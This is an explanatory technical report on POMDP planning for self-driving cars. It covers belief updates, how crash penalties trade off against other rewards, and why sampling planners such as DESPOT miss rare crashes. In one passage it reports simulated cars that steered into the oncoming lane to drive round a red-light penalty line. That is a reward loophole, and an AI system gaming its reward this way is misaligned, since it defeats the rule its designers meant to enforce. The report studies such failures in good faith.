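# POMDP planning for autonomous driving with crashes modelled as low payoffs

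## Driving with uncertain sensing as a decision problem

A self-driving car has to choose its speed and steering from noisy, incomplete sensor data. A parked van can hide a pedestrian from every camera on the car, and no sensor measures whether an oncoming driver means to turn. The standard mathematical model for such choices is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions without seeing the true state and receives only observations that depend on it. The idea goes back to Åström (1965) and Sondik (1971). *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* cites both and calls the POMDP "possibly the most general representation" for a single agent planning under uncertainty. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought the techniques from operations research into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable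 stochastic domains*.

The designers of a driving POMDP assign payoffs to possible outcomes, and they give a crash a very low one. This does not guarantee that the planner will avoid crashes, because the usual planner maximises the average payoff over possible outcomes. A crash counts against an action only in proportion to its probability, so the planner can still choose an action with a small enough chance of a crash if it saves time. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2017) uses self-driving cars as its motivating case and proposes that a planner should first rule out catastrophic outcomes, then maximise the average.

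### What goes into the model

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes the kind of situation a driving model has to cover. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car was passing a queue of stopped vehicles near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. A nine-year-old got out of the last vehicle in the queue and hurried into the road between it and the large SUV stopped in front. The Waymo car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 mph by the moment of contact. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation, and its *Waymo AV striking a child in the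 area of a school* (2026) gives the purpose as finding out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. That is mostly a planning question about how fast a car should drive past a gap it cannot see into when the gap is probably empty.

To pose the question as a POMDP, a designer first lists the possible *states*. A state describes everything that matters on the road at one moment. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, model almost exactly the Santa Monica case. Their state holds the position, speed and acceleration of the car, the same quantities for a possible pedestrian behind an obstacle, and a variable that is 1 if the pedestrian exists and 0 otherwise. In other models, the unknown is a pedestrian's intention rather than their existence. Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Intention-Aware Online POMDP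 Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, ran a self-driving golf cart across a busy university plaza in Singapore. Their state includes each pedestrian's goal, such as a shop entrance or a bus stop, which the cart can only infer from how the person walks.

The *actions* are the car's options at each step. The golf cart had three (accelerate, keep speed, decelerate), because a separate program steered it. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a current planner for city traffic that chooses among nine two-second manoeuvres. The car can follow any of three candidate paths exactly, or shifted one metre to the left or right.

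*Transitions* give the probability T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ when the car takes action a in state s. In *Online POMDP Planning For Vehicle Navigation In Densely Populated Area*, a thesis from the golf-cart project, Cai (2014) makes the next state uncertain by adding random noise to the cart's response to its controls. Pedestrians in that model tend to walk towards their goals but may drift to either side. The "Markov" in POMDP means that transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

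After each action the car receives an *observation* z, with probability O(z | s′, a). A range sensor pointed at a car 20 metres away might return 19.6 or 20.3, and the observation model gives the probability of each reading. In the occluded-pedestrian model of Chen and colleagues, the most important observation is whether a pedestrian is visible. The designer decides how much noise to include. Bai and colleagues treated measured positions as exact, since the errors were small and hardly affected the cart's decisions, and left the pedestrians' goals as the main unknown.

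A *reward* R(s, a) scores each step. The golf cart incurred a very large penalty if a pedestrian came within a small distance, and a large reward for reaching its destination. Smaller penalties discouraged dawdling and jerky changes of speed. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward i steps from now by γ to the power i. The POMDP also includes an *initial belief*, the probability that the planner gives to each state before the first action.

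### Updating the belief

An empty road and a road with a child behind a van can produce the same camera image, so a planner that treated the image as the state could not tell the two apart. A POMDP planner works from a belief instead, which is the probability it gives to each possible state. After taking action a and receiving observation z, it computes a new belief b′ from the old belief b by Bayes' rule:

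b′(s′) = η · O(z | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum on the right gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor O then weights each probability by how likely the observation was in that state, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner assigns probability 0.1 to a pedestrian standing behind a parked van and 0.9 to nobody being there. The car edges forward until it has a partial view of the space. Its detector reports a pedestrian with probability 0.8 if one is there and 0.05 if not. Nobody moves during the step, so the sum in the belief update leaves the probabilities at 0.1 and 0.9. If the detector reports a pedestrian, the two products are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Dividing each by their total, 0.125, raises the probability that someone is there to 0.64. If the detector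 reports nothing, the products are 0.02 and 0.855, and the probability falls to about 0.023.

That fall in belief is justified only because the car could see part of the space. If the van still blocked the whole view, the detector would be equally likely to report nothing whether or not a pedestrian was there, and the belief should stay at 0.1. For moving scenes, Chen and colleagues add a rule to their update that returns each hypothetical pedestrian to its original position as long as the car has seen nobody and the hiding place is still out of view. This prevents the hypothesis from fading merely because nobody has appeared.

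*BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows what can go wrong when a system carries no such hypothesis. In its example, another vehicle comes to hide a road user completely. SparseDrive, a learned driving system, drops the hidden road user as soon as direct evidence disappears and plans a path across the course that road user actually takes. The paper's own system keeps the hypothesis, and its plan leaves more room. This is only one illustrated scene, but it isolates the failure well.

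The *belief support* is the set of states to which the belief gives a probability above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood, so an observation can raise a low probability but not a probability of zero. A state outside the support therefore stays outside it unless some transition leads back in. Cai, who approximated the belief with 2,000 sampled states, points out that every sample could, by bad luck, assign the pedestrians the same goal. No later observation could then restore the other goals, even if people were plainly walking towards them. The thesis remedies this by mixing in fresh random samples when most of the weight has settled on a few old ones. Bai and colleagues used a simpler fix, a small smoothing term that keeps the probability of every goal above zero for every pedestrian.

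### Why the likeliest state is not enough

A planner can fail if it skips most of this machinery and treats the most probable state as true, as a short example from Bai and colleagues shows. A car approaches a person walking on the sidewalk. If the person will stay there, the car can speed up and pass, but if the person will step into the road, it should slow down. When the belief is 0.51 for staying and 0.49 for crossing, a planner that acts on the most probable state speeds up, even though the person is almost as likely to cross.

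Moments later the sensors detect the pedestrian turning towards the road, and the belief changes to 0.35 and 0.65. The second state is now the most likely, so the car brakes, but it is going too fast to stop in time and an accident follows.

Both updates in this story are correct. The change from 0.51 to 0.35 does not take strong evidence. By Bayes' rule, the new sensor data need only be about 1.9 times as probable from someone about to cross as from someone staying put. The mistake was the first decision, which ignored both the probability of almost one half that the person would cross and the better information about to arrive. A planner that looks ahead would compare accelerating now with holding speed for a moment, and would account for the car being unable to make use of a warning after accelerating. Holding speed loses a little time but keeps both responses available.

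The golf cart behaved this way in a real encounter. A pedestrian slowed down and stopped to make a phone call, and "standing still" became his most probable goal. The cart decelerated anyway, because the probability that he would walk on was still substantial and a mistake would have been serious. It drove past once that probability had fallen.

Bai and colleagues also compared their POMDP planner with a reactive controller in more than 10,000 simulated trials. The controller chose its speed from the distance to the nearest pedestrian, and they acknowledge that it was a weak baseline. They counted a near miss whenever the vehicle came within 0.5 metres of someone at more than 1 metre per second. The fraction of near misses was 0.0043 with the planner and 0.0192 with the controller, and the average trip took 38.6 seconds with the planner and 48.4 seconds with the controller.

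The 0.0043 is the more interesting figure for the question about crashes, because near misses still happened even though the model contained a very large collision penalty. The experiment does not show why. The simulated pedestrians replayed recorded walks and never reacted to the vehicle, the model of their movement was crude, and the planner had only a third of a second to compute. Some of the near misses may also have come from actions that the planner calculated to have the best expected payoff despite the risk. On the real cart, the designers supplemented the penalty by capping the speed at 1.5 metres per second and making the vehicle perform an emergency stop whenever a pedestrian came within half a metre.

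### Policies and payoffs

Distinguishing a risk the planner overlooked from one it accepted requires a few more definitions, which follow Chatterjee and colleagues with some terms changed. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, from the history of actions and observations. It cannot use the true state, which the car never observes. A *run* is one complete sequence of states and actions that can occur under a policy. A policy usually has many runs, since a pedestrian may or may not be there and may or may not step out.

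The *payoff* of a run is the sum of its rewards after discounting:

payoff = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

where rᵢ is the reward at step i. The *expected payoff* of a policy is the average payoff over all its runs, weighted by probability. Maximising it is the traditional aim of POMDP planning. The *worst-case payoff* is the lowest payoff of any run that is possible under the policy, however improbable that run may be. (Where the payoffs of possible runs sink towards a limit without reaching it, the limit counts as the lowest.)

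### The blocked junction

These quantities are easy to compute in a small example. A car waits at a junction where a building blocks its view of the side road. The side road is clear with probability 0.9, and another car is approaching with probability 0.1. The waiting car cannot tell which from its position. A safe crossing gives a payoff of 100 on the step after the crossing. The discount factor is 1/2, so each step of delay halves the value of that payoff. A crash ends the attempt with a payoff of 0. The waiting car has three actions.

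| Action | If the road is clear (0.9) | If it hides a car (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| GO | Crosses at once | Crashes |
| GAP | Crosses safely with probability 0.6; otherwise nothing changes | The same |
| LOOK | Spends one step revealing the road, then crosses safely | The same |

This junction example adapts the mining robot of Chatterjee and colleagues. Their robot must extract ore of one of two types without knowing which. It can use a mining mode that suits the common type but fails catastrophically on the rare one (GO here), a safe mode that works six times in ten (GAP), or a sensor (LOOK). The robot also has a fourth action, a mining mode that suits only the rare type. The junction example omits its counterpart, a way of crossing that is safe only when another car is coming. This omission loses nothing, since starting with that action has an expected payoff of only 5.

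The example drastically simplifies a problem that researchers treat as a POMDP. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) cites a planner by Hubmann and colleagues that accounts for vehicles that may be hidden and for what the car will be able to see later.

With GO, the car crosses with probability 0.9 and collects the 100 one step later, so the expected payoff is 0.9 × 1/2 × 100 = 45. The worst-case payoff is 0, which occurs if the other car is there. With LOOK, the car collects the 100 two steps later whether or not the other car is there, so the expected and worst-case payoffs are both 1/4 × 100 = 25.

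The third simple policy repeats GAP until it works. The first attempt contributes 0.6 × 1/2 × 100 = 30 to the expected payoff. Each further attempt contributes a fifth as much as the one before, because the car reaches it only if the last attempt failed (probability 0.4) and the delay halves the reward. The total is 30 + 6 + 1.2 + … = 37.5. This policy never crashes, but its worst-case payoff is also 0, because a long enough string of failures brings the payoff arbitrarily close to zero. A failed attempt doesn't change the car's belief about the side road, which stays at 0.9 and 0.1 by Bayes' rule, because GAP fails with probability 0.4 in both cases.

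Lowering the chance of a hidden car raises the expected payoff of GO, but doesn't change its worst-case payoff unless the chance falls to zero. If the chance were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the expected payoff would rise from 45 to 49.95. The worst-case payoff would stay at 0 because the hidden car would still be in the belief support.

With the original numbers, a planner that maximises expected payoff chooses GO and crashes at one such junction in ten. Its model and belief are correct and it has enough computing time, but it still chooses GO because the payoffs from the other nine crossings outweigh the crash. So far, though, the only penalty for a crash in the model is losing the payoff of 100 for a safe crossing.

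## Setting the payoff of a crash

The obvious fix for the blocked junction is to penalise the crash itself. Designers do this by giving it a negative reward, −C, called the *crash penalty*. The planner still maximises expected payoff, so its behaviour now depends on the size of C.

### The break-even penalty

Let p be the probability that the side road hides a car. A crash pays −C one step after GO, so discounting halves the penalty just as it halves the 100 for a safe crossing. The expected payoff of GO becomes

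50(1 − p) − pC/2

The best policy that never crashes is still to repeat GAP until it works, and its expected payoff stays at 37.5 whatever p and C are. GO wins when 50(1 − p) − pC/2 exceeds 37.5, which rearranges to

C < 25/p − 100

| Probability of a hidden car | Penalty below which the planner chooses GO |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 2,400 |
| 0.001 | 24,900 |
| 0.000001 | 24,999,900 |

At the original probability, p = 0.1, any penalty C above 150 makes the planner wait for a gap. But p changes from junction to junction while C stays the same. If the designer sets C = 1,000, the car waits wherever hidden cars are common. Where p is 0.001, though, GO is worth 49.45, so the planner chooses it.

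The condition is easier to understand as a bet. If the road is clear, GO yields 50 instead of 37.5, a gain of 12.5. If a car is there, GO yields −C/2 instead of 37.5, so with C = 1,000 the loss is 537.5. The loss is 43 times the gain, so the planner chooses GO whenever the odds against a hidden car are longer than 43 to 1.

Solving the same condition for p shows that the planner chooses GO whenever p is below 25/(C + 100). This threshold is above zero, so the planner accepts some risk of a crash at any finite penalty. With a penalty of one million, the threshold is about 1 in 40,000. A fleet that met a million junctions with p at 1 in 50,000 would choose GO at all of them, which is correct under the model's payoffs, and would crash about 20 times.

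Very large penalties cause their own problems. With C = 24,900, the choice depends on whether p is slightly above or slightly below 0.001, and a model of traffic would have to be extremely accurate to settle that. If the penalty is large enough, a modelling convenience like the smoothing term in the golf cart's belief update could stop a car by itself. Planners that estimate payoffs from random samples also get noisier estimates as C grows.

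### What driving rewards contain

A real driving reward has many more terms than the junction example. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort them into safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties, speed terms and penalties for straying from the lane centre among the most common terms in work with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Both reviews cover reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error, usually in simulation. A POMDP planner computes its decisions from a model instead, but both methods seek to maximise expected reward.

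Three recent reward functions show the range of crash payoffs. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by self-play, in which the cars learn from encounters with others driven by the same policy. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, trained a car to cross junctions without traffic lights. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) covers general city driving and bases the crash penalty on what the car hits.

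| | Arrival | Crash | Speed and progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisask and colleagues | 0.25 per waypoint | −C(1 + 0.1v), where v is speed in m/s and C is at most 1 | 0.00025 per step while moving along the road | Up to −0.01 per step of hard acceleration or braking |
| Li and colleagues | 50 | −50 | Penalty that grows with the square of the distance still to go | Penalty for large or abrupt control inputs |
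| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* | 25 | −10 for a vehicle, −15 for a pedestrian or cyclist | Rewards for progress and for holding a desired speed | Penalty for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes |

Recent POMDP planners also weigh safety against other goals. *HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) rewards fast arrival and heavily penalises collisions and near misses. The Vec-QMDP planner of Jin and colleagues trades off safety, efficiency and comfort, with safety dominating.

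*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* sets the penalty for leaving the road at 15, the same as for hitting a pedestrian and more than for hitting another car. If the car can only swerve off the road or hit another car, these penalties alone give hitting the other car the higher payoff.

Progress terms can undercut the crash penalty more directly. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. If each second of waiting subtracts 1 from the payoff and a crash subtracts 50, then waiting for more than 50 seconds lowers the payoff more than driving into the obstacle would. Whether 50 is a large penalty therefore depends on the other terms in the sum.

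A designer can also multiply reward terms instead of adding them. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies the reward for progress by factors for speed, comfort, lane position and time to collision (the time left before two vehicles would meet if neither changed course). Most of the factors lie between 0.1 and 1, so poor driving shrinks the reward for progress without turning it negative. The formula applies only to stretches of driving without a collision or a serious departure from the road. The paper scores those events separately, so the designer still has to choose the payoff of a crash.

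### Flat penalties and penalties that grow with speed

Li and colleagues subtract 50 from the payoff for any crash, at any speed. Abouelazm and colleagues object that a flat penalty is the same for a minor bump as for a high-speed collision with a pedestrian. They discuss a formula that takes speed into account, −x(v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed and x is a constant. LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, used this formula with x = 1,000, according to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021).

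The table shows how much the choice matters by giving the crash penalty at two speeds from the Santa Monica collision: 17 mph (7.6 m/s), the Waymo car's speed before it braked, and 6 mph (2.7 m/s), slightly above its speed at contact.

| Penalty | At 17 mph | At 6 mph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 50 (Li and colleagues) | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 1 + 0.1v (Sisask and colleagues, with C = 1) | 1.76 | 1.27 | 1.4 |
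| 1,000(v² + 0.5) (LeTS-Drive) | 58,300 | 7,700 | 7.6 |

*BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a POMDP planner with a cubic crash penalty. A penalty exactly proportional to the cube of speed would be about 23 times as large at 17 mph as at 6 mph.

If a crash carries the same penalty at any speed, braking gains nothing once a collision is unavoidable, and a comfort term makes hard braking a net loss. The speed term of Sisask and colleagues is weak but still large enough to make braking worthwhile. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph at their simulator's strongest braking takes a little over a second, lowers the crash penalty by 0.49 and adds about 0.12 in discomfort.

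Speed-dependent penalties are also small for slow crashes. By the break-even formula, a smaller C allows a larger p, so the planner may let the car creep forward despite a fairly high chance of touching someone. The 0.5 in the LeTS-Drive formula limits this by keeping the penalty at 500 or more even at near-zero speed. The formula also uses only the car's own speed, so a stationary car that another vehicle hits at 50 mph incurs the minimum penalty. *How to Brake?* (2025), which deals with emergency braking between a car ahead and a car behind, instead makes the penalty proportional to the relative velocity of the colliding vehicles.

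Some designers also vary the penalty with time. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides it by the number of simulated steps before the crash, so later crashes count for less, as they do under ordinary discounting.

### Kilometres per crash

Crash penalties in recent papers differ by a factor of thousands. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses −0.75, while *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a large negative number "like -3000". These figures do not show which design is more cautious, because a penalty matters only relative to the other rewards in the same model. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by 1,000 changes no decision.

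Knox and colleagues found a way to convert any such reward into a common unit. They compare three trips. In the first, the car stays parked. In the second, it reaches its destination. In the third, it drives well until it crashes halfway. They then look for the success probability q at which the reward function gives driving and staying parked the same expected payoff (that such a q exists is the continuity axiom of utility theory):

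payoff(parked) = q · payoff(success) + (1 − q) · payoff(crash)

At that *indifference point* the car completes q/(1 − q) successful trips for every crash. The crashing trip itself covers half the distance, which gives

kilometres per crash = (q/(1 − q) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose a reward function gives 0 for staying parked, 100 for completing a 1 km trip and −1,000 for a crash. The equation becomes 0 = 100q − 1,000(1 − q), so q is 1,000/1,100, or about 0.909. This corresponds to ten successful trips per crash, or 10.5 km of driving. A car that crashes every 11 km therefore scores higher than one that stays parked.

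The designer can also choose an acceptable crash rate first and calculate the penalty from it. With the same reward function, a penalty of about 200,000 would make staying parked preferable unless the car can drive 2,000 km per crash.

### What Knox and colleagues found

They applied their tests to published work on reinforcement learning for driving. They reviewed 19 papers and examined 10 of them in detail, writing to the authors to fill in what the papers left out. Nine of the 10 allowed the comparison between a parked car and a crash. (In the other, a crash seemed to be impossible.)

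Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher payoff to the drive that ended in a crash than to staying parked. For example, the reward function in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA adds 1 for every metre of progress and, in Knox and colleagues' reading, subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. A car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route scores about 501, and a parked car scores 0. The reward function in a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues penalises driving below the desired speed, so the parked car scored −3,711, while the one that crashed scored 175.

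One of the seven came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. They had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several papers, and they left out discounting. Small changes to those assumptions would not justify a function that gives a crash a payoff of 501.

The two remaining functions passed the first test but had very low indifference points. One comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on junctions with blocked views, the same problem as the example in this report. The function gives 1 for crossing, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume a four-second crossing of about 20 metres and a limit of 20 seconds. A successful crossing then scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and a car that never moves scores −1. The indifference point is q = 0.835, which is about five successful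 crossings per crash, or one crash every 0.11 km.

LeTS-Drive did better, at 1.02 km per crash. (The published working prints a crash payoff of −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and that is the value behind the 1.02 km.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far human drivers travel between crashes reported to the police. They started from US drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the most crashes per kilometre, and multiplied the crash rate by 37 to represent driving over the legal alcohol limit. Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, LeTS-Drive's, driving would be acceptable even at 2,000 times the resulting crash rate. The human figures omit unreported minor collisions, while a reward function may penalise any contact, but that difference is unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

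How designers choose the numbers helps to explain the results. All eight author teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive and adjusted the reward until the driving looked satisfactory. A penalty chosen this way reflects what helped one learning algorithm in one simulator, and choosing it doesn't require deciding how many crashes per kilometre would be acceptable.

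Thirteen of the 19 papers also used *reward shaping*, which means rewarding not only good outcomes but also behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good driving. Knox and colleagues warn against doing this without a proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

Abouelazm and colleagues recommend shaping the reward with a continuous penalty for risky situations, such as a short time to collision, because penalizing only crashes gives a near miss the same score as a safe drive. The added penalty gives a learner more feedback, since crashes are rare and near misses are common. It also makes the crash penalty harder to interpret, because the car now loses payoff for closeness as well as for contact, and some situations that count as close are safe.

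### Testing a reward function from 2026

The paper by Sisask and colleagues gives enough detail to repeat the calculation. They evaluated their cars with C = 1, the highest value used in training. A trip has up to eight waypoints, spaced on average five seconds apart at the speed limit. If the limit is 50 km/h, eight waypoints cover about 0.56 km and earn 2.0. A crash at that speed costs 1 + 0.1 × 13.9 = 2.39, so a car that crashes after four waypoints ends with −1.39. A parked car gets roughly 0. (The small rewards for moving and keeping to the lane add only about 0.2 over the whole trip, so they barely affect the result.)

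The indifference point is q = 0.41, which gives 0.66 km per crash. Dividing the 2.39 lost in a crash by the reward of 3.6 per kilometre gives the same distance. Trip length doesn't affect this calculation because the reward builds up evenly along the route. By this test, the reward function is slightly more tolerant of crashes than LeTS-Drive was in 2019.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* shows another way a crash payoff can fail. It gives a car 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision, and lets the car continue after crashing. A car that crashes once and then reaches its goal therefore scores 0.25, more than a car that stays parked.

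Yet a low indifference point does not mean that the trained cars crash every few hundred metres. Sisask and colleagues adapted their reward terms from an earlier system, Gigaflow, whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. Sisask and colleagues' cars performed worse overall, but the better of their two models had only 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian across three CARLA benchmarks. Another car was at fault in several of the vehicle collisions.

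Knox and colleagues' test offers only two options, driving with a given crash rate or not driving at all. A car on the road can usually also slow down, which reduces the reward very little in simulation. In the reward function of Sisask and colleagues, a one-second stop loses 0.0025 in reward for moving, plus a little for reaching later waypoints late. A crash at 50 km/h subtracts 2.39. If stopping lost only the reward for moving, it would be worthwhile whenever it removed a risk of such a crash greater than about 1 in 950.

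The indifference point is therefore best read as a check on whether the designer has thought about risk. It also predicts behaviour when caution greatly reduces the payoff, such as when a car with a poor view would otherwise have to wait a long time. At the blocked junction, the planner compares GO with GAP, and the break-even formula gives the crash penalty at which the two have equal value. A reward function with an indifference point of one crash every 0.66 km may still produce careful driving on an open road but lead the car to take a bad gamble at a blind corner.

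Sisask and colleagues also found a loophole in one of their other payoff terms. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises the car for crossing it. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had steered into the oncoming lane and driven round the line, and so avoided the penalty.

### Why designers keep the penalty low

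Knox and colleagues discuss one argument for small crash penalties. A reinforcement learner drives badly at first. If the penalty reflects how bad a crash really is, the best policy the learner can find is to stand still, because it drives too badly to be on the road. It then gathers no more experience and never improves. With a smaller penalty, it keeps driving long enough to learn.

They reply that this confuses the task with the training method. How bad a crash is does not depend on how well the car currently drives. A designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or can begin with a low collision weight and raise it to its true value during training, so that the finished policy is optimized for the full penalty.

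Results from Li and colleagues suggest that the worry is real, although they did not test this schedule. They compared a standard learner with one using Lagrangian relaxation, which automatically adjusts the weight on safety violations during training. On trips to random destinations through a junction, 21.1% of the standard learner's attempts ended in a crash or another serious violation, compared with 12.4% for the Lagrangian version. But the share of attempts in which the car got stuck rose from 3.5% to 13.1%, and the success rate stayed at about 75%. The results varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but on average the gain in safety came from cars getting stuck.

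*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by learning from other drivers' crashes, so the collision penalty does not have to be small enough for its own planner to risk crashing. Half-trained simulated cars and scripted disturbances produce accidents, and a neural network learns from the recordings to predict the probability of a collision. The planner then scores each candidate manoeuvre by its predicted return minus the collision penalty. The penalty has an upper limit, however, so a large enough gain in predicted return could in principle outweigh even a certain collision.

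The argument about learners that refuse to move applies only weakly to a POMDP planner like the one at the blocked junction. That planner is given its model and does not need to crash to learn, so its designer can set C according to what a crash is worth. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation already values small reductions in the risk of death, and its 2020 rate was equivalent to $11.6 million per life saved. If waiting for a clear view costs a passenger one cent's worth of time and every crash is fatal, the planner should wait unless the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 1.2 billion.

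## How planners search, and how they miss rare crashes

A crash penalty affects a decision only if the planner includes the crash when it calculates expected payoffs. At the blocked junction it always does, because the model has only a few states. A real road has far more possible futures than a computer can list in the time available, so planners sample only some of them. If the sample contains no crash, the planner makes the same choice whether the penalty C is 150 or a billion.

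### Why exact planning is out of reach

An exact planner would build a *belief tree*. The current belief is the root. A branch leaves it for each action, and each of those branches splits again for every observation that could follow. Each combination of action and observation leads to a new belief by Bayes' rule, and the branching starts over from there. The value of a belief, meaning the highest expected payoff the car can get from it, follows from Bellman's equation:

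V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) · R(s, a) + γ · Σ_z P(z | b, a) · V(b′) ]

Here b′ is the belief after action a and observation z. The planner works backwards from the ends of the tree. It averages over observations, which the car doesn't control, and takes the maximum over actions, which the car chooses. At the blocked junction, for example, LOOK leads to certainty either that the road is clear or that a car is coming. A safe crossing is worth 50 from both beliefs, so the average is 50, and discounting halves it to the 25 calculated earlier.

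With |A| actions, |Z| observations and H steps of lookahead, the tree has on the order of |A|^H · |Z|^H nodes. The golf cart has three actions, so with ten possible observations and ten steps, which cover a little over three seconds of driving, the tree has on the order of 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, nodes. A sensor that reports the position of every pedestrian on a plaza has far more than ten possible observations.

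Offline planners compute a policy in advance for every belief the car might reach. Online planners compute only the next action from the current belief, then plan again after the next observation. This takes much less computation, but it has to be done while the car is moving.

### One decision of an online planner

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes the online planner that controlled the golf cart's speed in Singapore. The planner starts each decision by drawing K *scenarios*. Each scenario has a start state sampled from the belief, such as a pedestrian behind the van who wants to reach the bus stop, and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 that determine all later chance events. If the pedestrian has a 1% chance of stepping out at each time step in the model, a number below 0.01 means they step out. Because the numbers are fixed, any sequence of actions has exactly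 one outcome in that scenario, so the planner tests every action against the same random numbers.

DESPOT searches a tree that contains every action but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. The tree's size is on the order of |A|^H · K. With K = 500 scenarios, the tree in the example above shrinks from 590 trillion nodes to about 30 million.

That is still too many to search in a third of a second, so DESPOT grows the tree one path at a time. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each node, extends the most promising path, and passes the improved bounds back up to the root. When time runs out, it returns the best action found. The car takes that action, receives an observation and updates its belief, then the next search begins.

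A small sample can also lead to overfitting. The planner might find a complicated policy that avoids all 500 sampled pedestrians but would hit one outside the sample. DESPOT therefore subtracts a small amount from a policy's estimated value for every decision point it contains. Ye and colleagues prove that if a problem has a good policy with few decision points, a modest number of scenarios is enough to find one nearly as good. In their experiments, 500 scenarios worked well on some very large problems.

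POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, also samples, but it runs one simulation at a time. Each simulation draws a start state from the belief and moves down the tree. At every node, it picks the action with the highest value of

average payoff so far + c · √(ln N / n)

where N counts visits to the node, n counts earlier tries of that action, and c is a constant. The second term makes the search return to actions that it has rarely tried. POMCP is simple and often works well, but Ye and colleagues warn that this rule can mislead it into being too greedy. It finds the best action eventually, though in the worst case that takes an absurdly long time.

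### Searches that contain no crash

Suppose a planner draws 500 scenarios, and an action leads to a crash with probability 0.001. The probability that none of the scenarios includes the crash is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so in about 61% of searches the planner evaluates the action without counting the crash penalty.

| Scenarios drawn | No crash in the sample, if its probability is 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
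|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |

The planner must sample about 3,000 scenarios to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one crash if crashes occur in 1 in 1,000 scenarios, and about 3 million if they occur in 1 in a million.

At the blocked junction, suppose the probability of a hidden car is 0.001 and C is 50,000, four times the break-even penalty. The true expected payoff of GO is then −0.05, against 37.5 for repeating GAP, so the planner should wait for a gap. But in 61% of searches, none of the 500 sampled scenarios contains the car, so the planner values GO at 50 and pulls out. In the other 39%, at least one scenario contains the car, which lowers the estimate to −50 or below, and the planner tries GAP. If that attempt fails, it searches again with fresh samples and may miss the car this time. Overall, it chooses GO at about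 72% of such junctions, and multiplying the penalty by a thousand would not change that.

This planner chooses GO only when its search happens to miss the car, so its estimated risk is zero every time it pulls out. That estimate is therefore poor evidence that pulling out is safe.

The error term in DESPOT's theoretical guarantee grows in proportion to the range of the rewards and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to K, the number of sampled scenarios. If the crash penalty is a thousand times larger, the planner therefore needs about a thousand times as many scenarios for the same accuracy.

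In *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (2019), Luo, Bai and colleagues examined the near-collisions in their own driving experiments with DESPOT. They found three main causes, all events that the planner had failed to sample: a pedestrian suddenly changing destination, the vehicle's deceleration command failing several steps in a row, and a distracted pedestrian walking straight into the vehicle. Three of the four researchers had worked on the golf cart, whose near misses in simulation had no clear explanation at the time. Given the later analysis, missed samples were probably part of the cause.

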